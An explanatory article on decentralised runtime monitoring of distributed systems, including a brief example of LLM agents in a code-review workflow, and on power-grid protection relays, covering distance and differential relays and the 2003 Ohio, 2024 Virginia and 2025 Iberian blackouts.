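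The main obstacle is the number of consistent cuts to check. If each of *n* processes records *m* events and they exchange no messages, there are (*m* + 1)ⁿ consistent cuts. Two processes with 100 events each have about 10,000, while ten such processes have about 10²⁰. Messages rule out some cuts, but usually not enough to make checking the rest practical. For arbitrary conditions, "possibly" detection is NP-complete, and no known method runs in time polynomial in the number of processes.

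Many practical rules are much easier to check because they join conditions that each concern one process, such as "A has the file open and B has the file open." A monitor can start by comparing the first period in which A had the file open with the first in which B did. If A's period ended before B's began, in Lamport's sense, it cannot overlap any later period of B's either, so the monitor discards it and moves on to A's next one. If B's period ended before A's began, the monitor discards B's instead. If neither period ended before the other began, they could have overlapped. Each comparison either finds a possible overlap or eliminates a period, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the records.

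Approximately synchronized clocks also help monitors put events in order. If two clocks never differ by more than 10 milliseconds, events with timestamps further apart than that have a known order. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to continuously changing signals in systems such as drone fleets and electrical grids. Its algorithm uses local records to work out which local states could have occurred at the same moment, and an approximate version could monitor up to 50 agents.

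### Deciding while messages are in transit

A gate cannot wait for every record to arrive before it decides. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives an example with AI agents that review a change to a program. One agent runs tests, another looks for security problems, and a third, the committer, merges the change if both approve it. The tests pass and the committer receives that result. A further test then fails, but the committer decides before it receives the new result, and merges the faulty change. A log of all messages in the order they were sent would show the failure before the merge.

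Bollig's monitors use *vector clocks* to track what each agent could have learned. Each agent keeps a list of how many events it has heard about from every other agent, and attaches the list to each message it sends. The recipient compares the list with its own and keeps the larger number for each agent. Messages also carry the latest known values of the facts in the rule. If an old message arrives after a newer one from the same sender, its lower counts stop it from overwriting newer information.

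Bollig gave a machine-checked proof that each agent's monitor evaluates the rule correctly for the events in that agent's causal past. The guarantee does not cover events the agent has not yet heard about, such as the failed test. To exclude that case, the workflow would have to make the committer wait until the tester confirms that no tests are still running.

The overhead is modest for small groups. With four participants, checking the code-review rule took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes per message with 2 participants to 17 kilobytes with 32.

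### Passing on the unresolved part of a rule

Monitors can also send messages of their own. In *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, Bauer and Falcone (2016) consider systems such as cars, where many components share one communication line and no central component collects all the sensor readings. A typical rule is that every occupied seat must have its belt fastened whenever the car is moving fast. Bauer and Falcone assume that all components work in lockstep and that a message sent in one step arrives in the next. These assumptions remove the uncertainty about the order of events, so the only remaining problem is that each monitor has just part of the information.

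Software monitors check rules written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A monitor can check such a rule by rewriting it after every step into what must still hold. For example, "eventually *p*" becomes "true" if *p* holds now, and "always *p*" becomes "false" if *p* fails now. Otherwise, each rule stays as it is.

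In the decentralised version, each component has a monitor that begins with a copy of the whole rule. At every step, each monitor does the following:

1. It reads its own component's state and joins any formulas it has received to its own with "and".
2. It fills in the facts about its own component. Where the formula depends on another component's current state, it writes that this fact held "one step ago", so that another monitor can look it up later.
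3. If the result is simply "true" or "false", it reports that verdict.
4. If the formula still contains unresolved facts about the past, it sends the whole formula to a monitor that can settle one of the oldest. It then keeps only a blank placeholder until it receives another formula.

One example is the rule that A and B never have the file open at the same time. If A doesn't have it open, the rule holds for this step whatever B does, so A's monitor doesn't need to send anything. If A does have it open, A's monitor sends B's monitor the condition that remains to be checked: "B did not have the file open one step ago, and the rule holds from now on". One step later, B's monitor checks its memory and reports a violation if B had the file open at the same time as A.

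With more components, the monitors may have to pass the formula on several times. Bauer and Falcone use the rule that *a*, *b* and *c* must eventually hold at the same time, where each of three monitors can observe only one of these facts. If all three first hold together at step 1, the monitor for *c* observes that *c* holds and passes on "*a* and *b* held one step ago, or the rule is still unmet". At step 2, the monitor for *a* confirms from memory that *a* held at step 1 and passes on the remaining condition about *b*. At step 3, the monitor for *b* confirms that *b* also held at step 1 and reports that the system has met the rule. A central monitor that received all three facts at once would have detected this at step 1.

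Bauer and Falcone prove that a decentralised system of *n* monitors reaches every verdict that a central monitor using the same rewriting would reach, at most *n* steps later. It never reports a verdict that the central monitor would not. Each local monitor needs to store only its last *n* observations.

### How many messages this saves

Bauer and Falcone tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated rules of each size, with three components and random events. In the basic comparison, each fact had a 50% chance of holding at each step, and every component reported to the central monitor at every step. The decentralised monitors sent 13% to 26% as many messages as the central setup. For the largest rules, they averaged 52 messages instead of 217 and reached a verdict after 73.0 steps instead of 72.4. The longest delay was three steps. For rules modelled on common patterns in real specifications,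 the decentralised monitors sent 2% to 22% as many messages.

These savings depend heavily on the comparison with a central monitor that receives unnecessary messages. Components could instead report only when a fact changes, since no message would then mean no change. Under that policy, with the same 50% chance, the decentralised monitors sent 28% to 60% as many messages as the central setup.

When each fact had only a 1% chance of holding at each step, the result reversed for most rules. The largest random rules took 24 messages without a central monitor and 5 with one. For the rules based on common patterns, the decentralised monitors sent 2.9 to 9 times as many messages as the central arrangement. Many facts that matter for safety, such as whether an alarm is on or a door is open, rarely change, so this comparison may be more relevant to many real systems.

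The number of messages is also an incomplete measure of cost, because a message may contain a single fact or a long formula. El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018), in *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, measured the amount of data as well. They compared three arrangements that Colombo and Falcone (2016), in *Organising LTL monitors over distributed systems with a global clock*, had also studied:

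- In *orchestration*, every component sends its observations to one main monitor.
- In *migration*, the unresolved rule moves from one component to another, much as in Bauer and Falcone's method.
- In *choreography*, the designer splits the rule into smaller rules and arranges their monitors in a tree, in which each monitor sends its verdict to the one above.

The table gives averages for random rules over six components, with one of the four kinds of random events that El-Hokayem and Falcone used. The data column uses units based on bytes.

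| Arrangement | Delay (rounds) | Messages per round | Data per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.70 | 6.98 | 96 |
| Migration | 1.82 | 0.53 | 133 |
| Choreography | 2.59 | 5.80 | 52 |

Migration needed by far the fewest messages but sent the most data, because each message contained everything still unresolved. The amount of data also varied widely, with a standard deviation more than twice the average. Choreography sent the least data, since its messages contain little more than a verdict and a time, but it was the slowest. Orchestration was the fastest. No arrangement was best on all three measures, so the choice depends on whether a system most needs to reduce delay, the number of messages or the amount of data sent.

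Averages over random rules can hide very poor results for particular ones. El-Hokayem and Falcone also tested six published rules for Chiron, a user-interface program that they divided into four components. One rule forbids the program from ending while an "artist", a part that draws the display, is still registered for events. Choreography's average delay for this rule was 1 round, about the same as orchestration's. A nearly identical rule requires an artist always to unregister before the program ends. Choreography's average delay for that rule was 116.5 rounds, in runs of only 279 events. For a third rule, it was 133.9 rounds.

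The cause was how the software split the rules. It assigned each piece to the component that piece mentioned most often and broke ties alphabetically. For these two rules, the resulting monitors had to wait for one another for much of the run. A delay of 100 rounds may be acceptable for an audit, but it makes a gate useless. Designers therefore need to test how each rule is divided, even if the general method is sound.

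### When communicating monitors match a central one

Bauer and Falcone's proof covers rules about a single run of the system. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Anastasiadi and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for rules that compare several traces, which may come from separate runs or from different processes in the same run. One example is "if event *a* occurs in some trace, then there is another trace in which *b* does not occur afterwards". The monitor on one trace cannot check this rule alone, because it needs information about when *a* occurred in other traces.

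Aceto and colleagues give one procedure that turns a rule into a central monitor with access to every trace, and another that turns it into a group of monitors, one per trace, that send each other messages. They prove that the central monitor and the group are *weakly bisimilar*. Roughly, this means that each can match the other's steps, ignoring internal messages, so someone who saw only the events and verdicts could not tell which was running. Both report a violation whenever one occurs and never give a wrong verdict.

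The proof has two restrictions, which are also stated in the longer journal version, *Centralized vs. Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2025). First, it excludes rules built with an operator for things that must happen eventually, which the central monitor doesn't cover either. Second, the decentralised procedure excludes rules that choose afresh at every step which traces to compare, such as the rule that whenever *a* occurs in one trace, it must occur in some other trace at the same step. The central procedure can handle this rule, and a different decentralised design might too.

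Because weak bisimilarity ignores internal messages, the result also does not show how many messages the monitors need. It shows that a group of local monitors can give the same verdicts as a central one. In Bauer and Falcone's experiments, local monitors can need far fewer messages than a central monitor, or far more.

These results suggest that how information flows matters more for detection than where the monitors run. Placement still has practical consequences. Aceto and colleagues point out that a central monitor is a single point of failure and has to store every trace, while local monitors can keep more of the data private.

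### Protocols that individual monitors cannot check

All these methods need information to get from one monitor to another. In a system of agents, an *interaction protocol* specifies who may send which message and when. Monitors cannot check some of these protocols if each one observes only the messages that its own agent sends or receives and does not communicate with the others.

Suppose Alice must pay Bob before Carol sends a parcel to Dave. The monitors on Alice and Bob observe only the payment, and those on Carol and Dave observe only the parcel. If Carol sends the parcel first, all four monitors record the same events as in a correct run, so none can detect the violation.

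Choices in a protocol cause a similar problem. A protocol might allow either Alice to pay Bob or Carol to pay Dave, but not both. If both payments occur, each monitor observes at most one of them, which is allowed on its own, so no single monitor has evidence of a violation.

Angelo Ferrando, Davide Ancona and Viviana Mascardi developed DecAMon, an algorithm that finds how far a designer can divide the monitoring of a protocol. It looks for ways to group the agents, with one monitor per group, so that the monitors together catch exactly the violations a central monitor would. In the parcel example, one monitor covering both Bob and Carol is enough, because it observes the order of the payment and the parcel. Alice and Dave can keep separate monitors.

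Alternatively, Bob's monitor could send a message to Carol's, but this requires a connection that the agents do not have. Attaching information to the agents' existing messages, as vector clocks do, would not help, because no message in the protocol goes from Alice or Bob to Carol or Dave. The operator has to add a message, and Carol's monitor has to hold back the parcel until that message arrives.

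### When monitors themselves fail

Bauer and Falcone's method needs every monitor to keep working. If a monitor crashes while holding the only copy of an unresolved formula, that part of the check is lost. El-Hokayem and Falcone assume that every message eventually arrives, that no monitor sends false information, and that all components share a logical clock that counts rounds.

If messages can take any length of time, a monitor cannot tell a crashed neighbour from a slow one. Waiting for the neighbour may take forever, so the monitor has to give a verdict on partial information. Pierre Fraigniaud, Sergio Rajsbaum and Corentin Travers proved in 2014 that "true" and "false" are not always enough for this. For any number *k* up to the number of monitors, there is a rule that requires at least *k* different verdicts, and they describe monitors that can check it with *k* + 1.

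Suppose, for example, that every request must have an answer and that each monitor gives one verdict, which it cannot withdraw. The operator looks only at which verdicts have appeared.

- One monitor observes a request and hears nothing from the others. They may all have crashed, so its verdict, "bad", has to raise an alarm by itself.
- Another monitor then observes the answer. Everything is now in order, so its verdict, "good", has to cancel the alarm.
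- A further monitor observes a new request without an answer. It has to raise the alarm again, but "bad" and "good" have both already appeared, and together they mean that all is well. It needs a third verdict, such as "bad again".

An operator who treats every "bad" as final wouldn't need the extra verdict, but would stop the system whenever an answer was merely slow to reach the monitors. Adding verdicts also doesn't protect against a monitor that an attacker controls. Such a monitor could report an answer that nobody sent, and the others would cancel a justified alarm.

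## Why do power grids check each piece of equipment first?

A relay that protects a high-voltage line has a few hundredths of a second to decide, whereas a software monitor can often wait for a message. The relay also has to work even when its communication link is down. Most relays therefore decide from measurements at or near the equipment they protect.

Power grids check each piece of equipment for *faults*, which are unintended paths for electric current, usually short circuits between two conductors or between a conductor and the ground. Lightning can cause a fault by sparking across an insulator, and so can a branch that touches a line. The current may rise to ten times its usual value, and since heating grows with the square of the current, the wire heats up a hundred times as fast. The voltage around the fault also collapses, so nearby generators can't deliver their power. They speed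 up, and may fall out of step with the rest of the grid within a fraction of a second.

Alternating current in North America completes 60 cycles a second, so one cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds. A modern relay detects a fault in roughly one cycle. It then signals a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt the fault current, and the breaker takes another two or three cycles to stop the current. Together, these steps take 50 to 70 milliseconds. A control room typically receives new measurements only every few seconds, so the breaker has usually opened before an operator could know about the fault.

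A case from West Tennessee shows the harm delay can cause. *Local and Wide-Area Network Protection Systems Improve Power System Reliability* (Guzmán, Tziouvaras and colleagues, 2004) describes a circuit breaker fault at a substation that had no relays to protect its busbar (the conductor that joins the lines there) or to respond to a failed breaker. Relays further away had to stop the current, which took more than a second. Voltage in the area fell below 75% of normal. In the hot weather, motors began to stall, which pulled the voltage down further. It stayed low for more than ten seconds, and the system lost more than 700 megawatts.

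### Overcurrent relays

The simplest relay measures the current at one point and trips the breaker when the current exceeds a threshold. Many wait before they trip, and wait less when the current is larger. One international standard sets the delay in seconds at

t = T × 0.14 / [(I/S)^0.02 − 1],

where I is the measured current, S is the threshold, and T is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With a threshold of 400 amperes and a multiplier of 0.1, the relay trips after 1.0 seconds at 800 amperes and after 0.3 seconds at 4,000.

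This works well on a line that carries power from one source to a row of villages. The engineer gives the relay farthest from the source the shortest delay and adds about 0.3 seconds for each relay closer to the source. If a fault occurs in the last village, the farthest relay trips first and the other villages keep their power. But the relay next to the source has the longest delay, even though faults there draw the most current.

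High-voltage grids are harder to protect this way because they have many sources, and current can reach a fault from several directions. Suppose a 230-kilovolt line runs 100 km from substation A to substation B, and another line runs 80 km from B to C. Each kilometre has an impedance (the alternating-current counterpart of resistance) of 0.4 ohms. The grid behind A has an impedance Z, which is lower when more power stations are running. If a fault occurs x kilometres from A, the current through A is roughly

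I = V₀ / (Z + 0.4x),

where V₀ is the normal voltage between a conductor and the ground, here 133 kilovolts.

At night, with few power stations running, Z might be 30 ohms. A fault 60 km from A then draws 133,000 / (30 + 24), or about 2,460 amperes. By day Z might be 10 ohms, and a fault 110 km from A draws the same current, 133,000 / (10 + 44). The relay at A should trip at once for the night fault, which is on its own line, but leave the day fault to the relays on the line from B to C. If the relay measures only the size of the current, no threshold can separate the two faults.

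### Distance relays and their three zones

A distance relay also measures the voltage at A. During a fault that voltage is 0.4x × I, the amount needed to drive the current along x kilometres of line. Dividing it by the current gives

V / I = 0.4x,

and the impedance of the grid behind A drops out. In the example, the voltage at A is about 59 kilovolts for the night fault and 108 for the day fault. The relay calculates 24 ohms and 44 ohms, which correspond to 60 km and 110 km.

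The relay sits at one end of the line and receives nothing from the other end, yet it can estimate what has happened over 100 km away because the line itself carries the evidence. The estimate may be off by several per cent, however, since the instruments and the data on the line are imperfect. If engineers told the relay to trip at once for anything up to 40 ohms, the full length of the line, a 5% error could make it trip for a fault 5 km beyond B. They therefore usually divide its reach into three zones. Typical settings for the relay at A would be:

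| Zone | Rule for the setting | Impedance | Reach from A | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of line A–B | 32 ohms | 80 km | None |
| 2 | 120% of line A–B | 48 ohms | 120 km | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | Line A–B plus 120% of line B–C | 78.4 ohms | 196 km | 1.0 seconds |

The relays at the other ends follow the same rules for their own lines. What happens depends on where the fault is:

- **60 km from A.** The relay at A calculates 24 ohms and trips at once. The relay at B that faces A calculates 16 ohms and also trips at once. Only the line from A to B goes out of service.
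- **90 km from A.** The relay at B trips at once, but the one at A calculates 36 ohms, which is in zone 2. It goes on feeding the fault for 0.4 seconds.
- **110 km from A, on the line to C.** The relay at A calculates 44 ohms and starts its 0.4-second timer. The relay at B that faces C calculates 4 ohms and trips at once. Current from A stops flowing to the fault, and the timer at A resets.
- **170 km from A.** The relay at B that faces C calculates 28 ohms. Its zone 1 ends at 25.6 ohms, so it trips after 0.4 seconds. The relay at A would trip only if the fault were still there after a full second.

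For a fault at 110 km, the relay at A detects enough to trip at once, but it waits because a relay closer to the fault should be able to deal with it. Only this delay keeps the healthy line in service. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, point out that if the timer in an older relay sticks closed, the relay trips immediately for a fault on the neighbouring line.

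The calculation becomes less reliable beyond B, where other lines may also feed the fault. Their current raises the voltage at A without passing through A. If they supply r times as much current as A does, a fault y kilometres beyond B gives

V / I = 40 + 0.4y × (1 + r).

With r = 2, the fault 10 km beyond B appears at 52 ohms instead of 44, so it falls outside zone 2. The fault 70 km beyond B appears at 124 ohms, outside all three zones, so the relay at A doesn't respond. Engineers can extend zone 3, but a relay with a longer reach is more likely to trip when a line is merely carrying a heavy load, as happened in the 2003 blackout.

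### Differential relays

A differential relay compares the currents at all the terminals of a piece of equipment. In a healthy line or transformer, the current entering equals the current leaving, after correcting for the transformer's change of voltage. If the currents don't balance, some current is escaping through a fault inside the equipment.

In this comparison, a differential relay is a small group-level check, and an internal fault is a relational violation. A current of 6,000 amperes entering one end of a line might be feeding a fault on the line or one beyond it. The relay distinguishes between them by comparing the currents at both ends. If 6,000 amperes leave the other end, the fault is elsewhere. If another 4,000 amperes enter there, 10,000 amperes are flowing into a fault on the line.

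Measurement errors complicate the comparison, because they grow with the current. Suppose a distant fault draws 10,000 amperes through a healthy line, and the instrument at one end reads 5% low. The relay then calculates a difference of 500 amperes, although nothing is leaking. Designers deal with this by making the threshold rise with the current. With both currents counted as positive when they flow into the equipment, the relay calculates

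D = |I₁ + I₂| and R = ½(|I₁| + |I₂|),

and trips if D exceeds, say, 0.25 × R as well as a small fixed minimum. For the distant fault, D is 500 and the threshold is about 2,440, so the relay does not trip. For the fault on the line, D is 10,000 and the threshold is 1,250, so it trips.

The two measurements must also be aligned in time. At 60 cycles a second, an error of one millisecond makes a steady 1,000 amperes look like a leak of about 375. On a transformer, one relay can read both sides through short cables. On a 100 km line, the relays need a communication link and a way to correct for its delay, much like the software monitors that rely on closely synchronised clocks. Barnes and colleagues list transformers, busbars and generators as the usual places for differential relays.

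A wider view can also reduce coverage. A differential relay can locate a fault inside its boundaries with little ambiguity, but it does not protect adjacent equipment. A distance relay is less exact but can provide backup if a neighbouring relay fails. Operators often install both on important lines.

### Selectivity and backup

Protection is *selective* if it disconnects only the faulty piece of equipment. Engineers divide the grid into protection zones, such as one for each generator, transformer, busbar and line, with breakers at the borders. Neighbouring zones overlap slightly around each breaker, because a fault in a gap between zones would not trigger a fast relay. A fault in the overlap disconnects two pieces of equipment, which engineers accept because the overlap is small.

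Relays and breakers sometimes fail, so the protection against each fault needs a backup. Within the same substation, a *breaker-failure relay* opens the other breakers on the same busbar if current still flows perhaps 0.15 seconds after the order to trip. Relays at neighbouring substations provide remote backup through zones 2 and 3. In the example, the main relay and breaker should stop the fault within 0.07 seconds. If they fail, the breaker-failure relay has until about 0.25 seconds to stop it, and zone 2 trips at 0.4 seconds if the fault remains.

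Protection acts in this order because each later step disconnects more of the grid. If the relay at B clears a fault on the line to C, the grid loses that line. If remote backup has to clear it, every line that feeds B must open at its far end, and everything that depends on B loses power. That is roughly what happened in West Tennessee, where the substation lacked the narrower relays. Some of the remote zone 3 relays there also tripped while voltage was low, which weakened the grid further. Guzmán and colleagues, most of whom worked for a relay manufacturer, recommend replacing zone 3 with breaker-failure relays and a direct trip signal to the far end.

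Checking each piece first is consistent with the rule that more information never makes the best possible check worse. Faults are nearly always local, and the evidence is strongest next to them. A wider check would add little information about most faults, and if it acted first it would often disconnect healthy equipment. Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, describes both main and backup protection as focused on individual elements of the grid, even though a backup relay may respond to events two lines away. Separate schemes protect the grid as a whole.

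### Dependability and security

Engineers judge a relay by its dependability and its security. Barnes and colleagues define *dependability* as always clearing a fault on the protected equipment, and *security* as never operating wrongly when there is no such fault. ("Security" here has nothing to do with attackers.) If a relay's measurements stay the same, changing its threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

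For example, the differential relay above has a rising threshold, which keeps it from tripping when a distant fault exposes a measurement error. But suppose 2,200 amperes enter a line and 1,800 leave, because a small fault on the line draws 400. The threshold is 0.25 × 2,000, or 500 amperes, so the relay misses the fault. A lower threshold would catch it but leave less room for measurement error.

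The same choice arises when relays at the two ends of a line exchange signals. These can remove the 0.4-second delay for a fault near the far end of the line, as in the 90 km case. In a *permissive* scheme, a relay trips at once only if the other end signals that it also detects a fault in the direction of the line. In a *blocking* scheme, the relay trips unless the other end signals that the fault is outside the line. If the link fails, the permissive scheme loses its fast trip and falls back on the slower zones, while the blocking scheme may disconnect a healthy line because of a nearby fault outside it. Barnes and colleagues note that blocking thus favours dependability, and describe a version that sends a continuous tone so that a broken link is obvious before any fault occurs.

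Adding relays can reduce missed faults at the expense of more unwanted trips, do the reverse, or reduce both. Suppose each relay misses 1% of the faults it should clear and trips for 1% of the outside faults it should ignore, and errors in different relays are independent.

| Arrangement | Faults missed | Wrong trips for outside faults |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
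| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Whether voting among three relays avoids the trade-off depends on how independently they fail. If a technician copies the same wrong setting into all three, they all make the same mistake. Some utilities used to buy their backup relays from a different manufacturer for this reason. Barnes and colleagues advise against it because different models take more work to configure, which makes wrong settings more likely. They also doubt that the relays would fail independently, since manufacturers tend to buy parts from the same suppliers.

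Utilities have traditionally favored dependability, accepting some wrong trips to avoid missing a fault. They do so because an uncleared fault can destroy a transformer, while operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single element. This argument is weaker during a disturbance, when a wrong trip removes a second element just after the first.

### How often protection goes wrong

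The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids, collects reports of *misoperations*. In a misoperation, protection fails to trip, trips too late or trips unnecessarily. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations.

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations during 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The rate was 6.4% in 2020, and NERC found the decline statistically significant. Regional rates in 2024 ranged from 4.3% in Texas to 12.3% in the north-eastern region, which covers New York, New England and part of Canada.

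Misoperation rates for 2025 in two regions were close to those for the year before. The Midwest Reliability Organization's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* gives a rate of 6.3% for its area (198 misoperations in 3,127 operations). WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3% for the western grid in the last three months of the year (53 misoperations in 1,223 operations). *NERC MISOPS*, a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of misoperation in NERC's data. One would expect this from a system that favours dependability.

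The total behind the 5.6% rate leaves out the many occasions when relays correctly did nothing, such as when a fault occurred on the next line. The rate is therefore not the chance that a relay trips without cause, and it can't be used to calculate a detection advantage, which requires the share of harmless cases that set off a trip. The rate also depends on the weather. MRO notes that many misoperations happen without a fault, and that the number of these stays fairly steady from year to year. In a year with few storms, relays have fewer faults to clear correctly, so the rate goes up even if the equipment works just as well. In the north-eastern region, where about half of misoperations happen without a fault, operations fell by 11% in 2024 while misoperations rose by 32%. NERC attributes part of that rise to flooding, repeated failures of equipment still awaiting repair, and a change in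 how one company reports.

NERC reports that incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes of misoperations across the continent. MRO's area had 78 misoperations between June and September 2025. Human errors in settings, logic, design or work on site caused 49% of them, and equipment failures caused 36%. Incorrect settings alone accounted for 24%, and relay failures or malfunctions for 17%.

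A relay can be in perfect working order but have a setting that is wrong for its place in the grid. Barnes and colleagues point out that modern digital relays can test much of their own hardware but cannot check whether their settings are valid. To find such an error, someone has to compare the setting with the lines, generators and other relays around it, ideally before a fault exposes it. Even careful maintenance can introduce an error, since a technician may forget to restore the original settings after a test.

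Misoperations are much more common in larger disturbances. NERC examined 60 transmission events in 2024 serious enough to meet its criteria for analysis, and 34 (57%) involved a misoperation. The criteria partly explain the high share. One type of qualifying event is an unexpected loss of at least three pieces of equipment, contrary to the grid's design, caused by a common disturbance. A single fault seldom removes that many when protection works properly.

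## How can relays that work as designed black out a grid, and what do grid-wide schemes add?

A relay can follow its settings exactly and still make a disturbance worse, because when it opens a line, the power on that line moves to others. Suppose three parallel lines carry 600 megawatts each into a city, and the relay on each line trips above 1,000. If a storm brings down one line, the other two carry 900 megawatts each and stay in service. If a second line fails, the last one has to carry 1,800, so its relay disconnects it, which protects the wire from damage but leaves the city without power.

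Something like this happened in the 2003 North American blackout, a 2024 near miss in Virginia, and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. In the Spanish case, some of the devices also had settings that broke the rules.

### Ohio, August 2003

From 15:05 on 14 August 2003, one high-voltage line after another in north-eastern Ohio touched trees and tripped. Their power shifted to the remaining lines, including the 345-kilovolt line from Sammis to Star. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected that line, although the line had no fault. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) attributes the trip to a zone 3 relay, the long-reaching backup part of a distance relay.

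A distance relay divides voltage by current, and a low ratio normally indicates a fault. Heavy load raises the current and tends to pull down the voltage, and both changes lower the ratio. The 230-kilovolt relay in the earlier example had a zone 3 reach of 78.4 ohms. At normal voltage, its line could carry about 675 megawatts before the ratio fell that low. At 85% of normal voltage, it could carry only about 490, because the ratio for a given amount of power is proportional to the square of the voltage.

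Distance relays also compare the timing of the current and the voltage. Under ordinary load the two rise and fall nearly together, while in a short circuit the current lags well behind. But the current also lags when a line delivers a lot of *reactive power*, which flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Reactive flow on the Sammis-Star line was almost ten times its level earlier in the day. The Task Force concluded that the relay could no longer distinguish the load from a remote fault, and that it "operated as it was designed to do".

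The relay measured conditions at one end of one line and received no information about the earlier outages. The control rooms also had incomplete information. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed, the regional coordinator's computer model of the grid lacked correct data, and operators had no consistent way to follow conditions outside their own areas.

In the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to operate like zone 3 relays. The loss of one line at 16:09:06 raised the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area from 200 to 2,300 megawatts. At 16:10:38.6 northern Ohio lost its last 345-kilovolt link to the east. Power from Ontario into Michigan then jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700, and relays between Pennsylvania and New York tripped as though the surge were a fault. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units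 at 265 power plants had shut down.

Without these relay trips, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before they sagged far enough to cause a fault. The Task Force thought this could have given operators time to recognise the problem and disconnect some customers. It therefore held that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. It is uncertain whether the operators would have used the extra time, since they had already gone an hour without grasping how serious the situation was.

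### Virginia, July 2024

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it several times, at different ends of the line. Each attempt renewed the fault, producing six faults in 82 seconds. The relays cleared every fault correctly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds, but each time the local voltage fell to 25–40% of normal.

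According to NERC's *Incident Review* (2025), the protection inside data centres caused what happened next. Their backup systems switch to batteries or a flywheel as soon as the voltage dips, and many battery systems return to the grid once it recovers. Some sites also count the dips, typically moving the whole site to backup power after three in one minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it manually.

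The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at that moment, out of a total loss of about 1,500 megawatts. Each line relay had detected a real fault, and each counter had correctly recorded three dips. The grid's operators had not anticipated that so many sites would disconnect together. With typical settings, the counters would not have triggered if the reclosing sequence had left more than a minute between the second dip and the third.

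The harm was small. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage rose to 107% of normal until operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. But this kind of simultaneous switching gets more dangerous as data centres grow. An unnecessary switch to backup power does the owner of a single site little harm compared with a computer failure, and the owner doesn't bear the consequences for the grid when dozens of sites switch at once.

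A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 in the morning. The relays again cleared the fault normally, but data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused other data centres using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The net loss of demand was about 3,800 megawatts. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30.

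### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In Spain, disconnections at high voltage set off a much longer chain. A power line both produces and consumes reactive power. When it carries little load, it produces more than it consumes, which pushes the voltage up. Grid operators keep the voltage down with generators and *shunt reactors* (large coils) that absorb reactive power.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that generated 100 megawatts and absorbed 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 if its output fell to 50 megawatts, and none if it disconnected.

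On 28 April 2025, operators dealt with two episodes of *oscillation*, in which power swings back and forth between regions. They cut exports and reconnected some lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page final report by a European panel, describes what followed:

- **From 12:32:00.** Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Smaller wind and solar plants reduced theirs by a further 208 megawatts, or disconnected, for unknown reasons.
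- **12:32:57.** A transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage and cut off 355 megawatts of generation.
- **12:33:16.** Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 megawatts.
- **12:33:17 to 12:33:18.** Another 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces.
- **12:33:19.** Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21.** The alternating-current lines to France opened.

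Each time generation was lost, the grid absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Spain and Portugal then lost their entire electricity supply. The trade site Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

The first transformer trip shows how little information each device had. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the transformer's protection responded to the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, while the 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European upper limit of 420. An operator who checked only the 400-kilovolt side would have found nothing wrong. Nobody could monitor most of the small rooftop solar systems that disconnected at high voltage.

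ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, concludes that the blackout had no single root cause. Some conventional generators did not provide the reactive power that the rules required. Operators had connected only about 58% of the shunt reactor capacity by 12:32, and the rest needed manual switching, which took too long.

Some devices did not work as the rules intended. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that some generators had overvoltage settings below the required limits, and that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in its earlier factual report. Disconnecting too early was a local violation, which a check of the plant's settings could have found in advance.

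The rules were also incompatible with one another. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, while some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. The grid and all its generators could therefore comply with the rules and still have almost no margin before a mass disconnection. The evidence doesn't establish how much of the cascade would still have happened if every plant's settings had been lawful.

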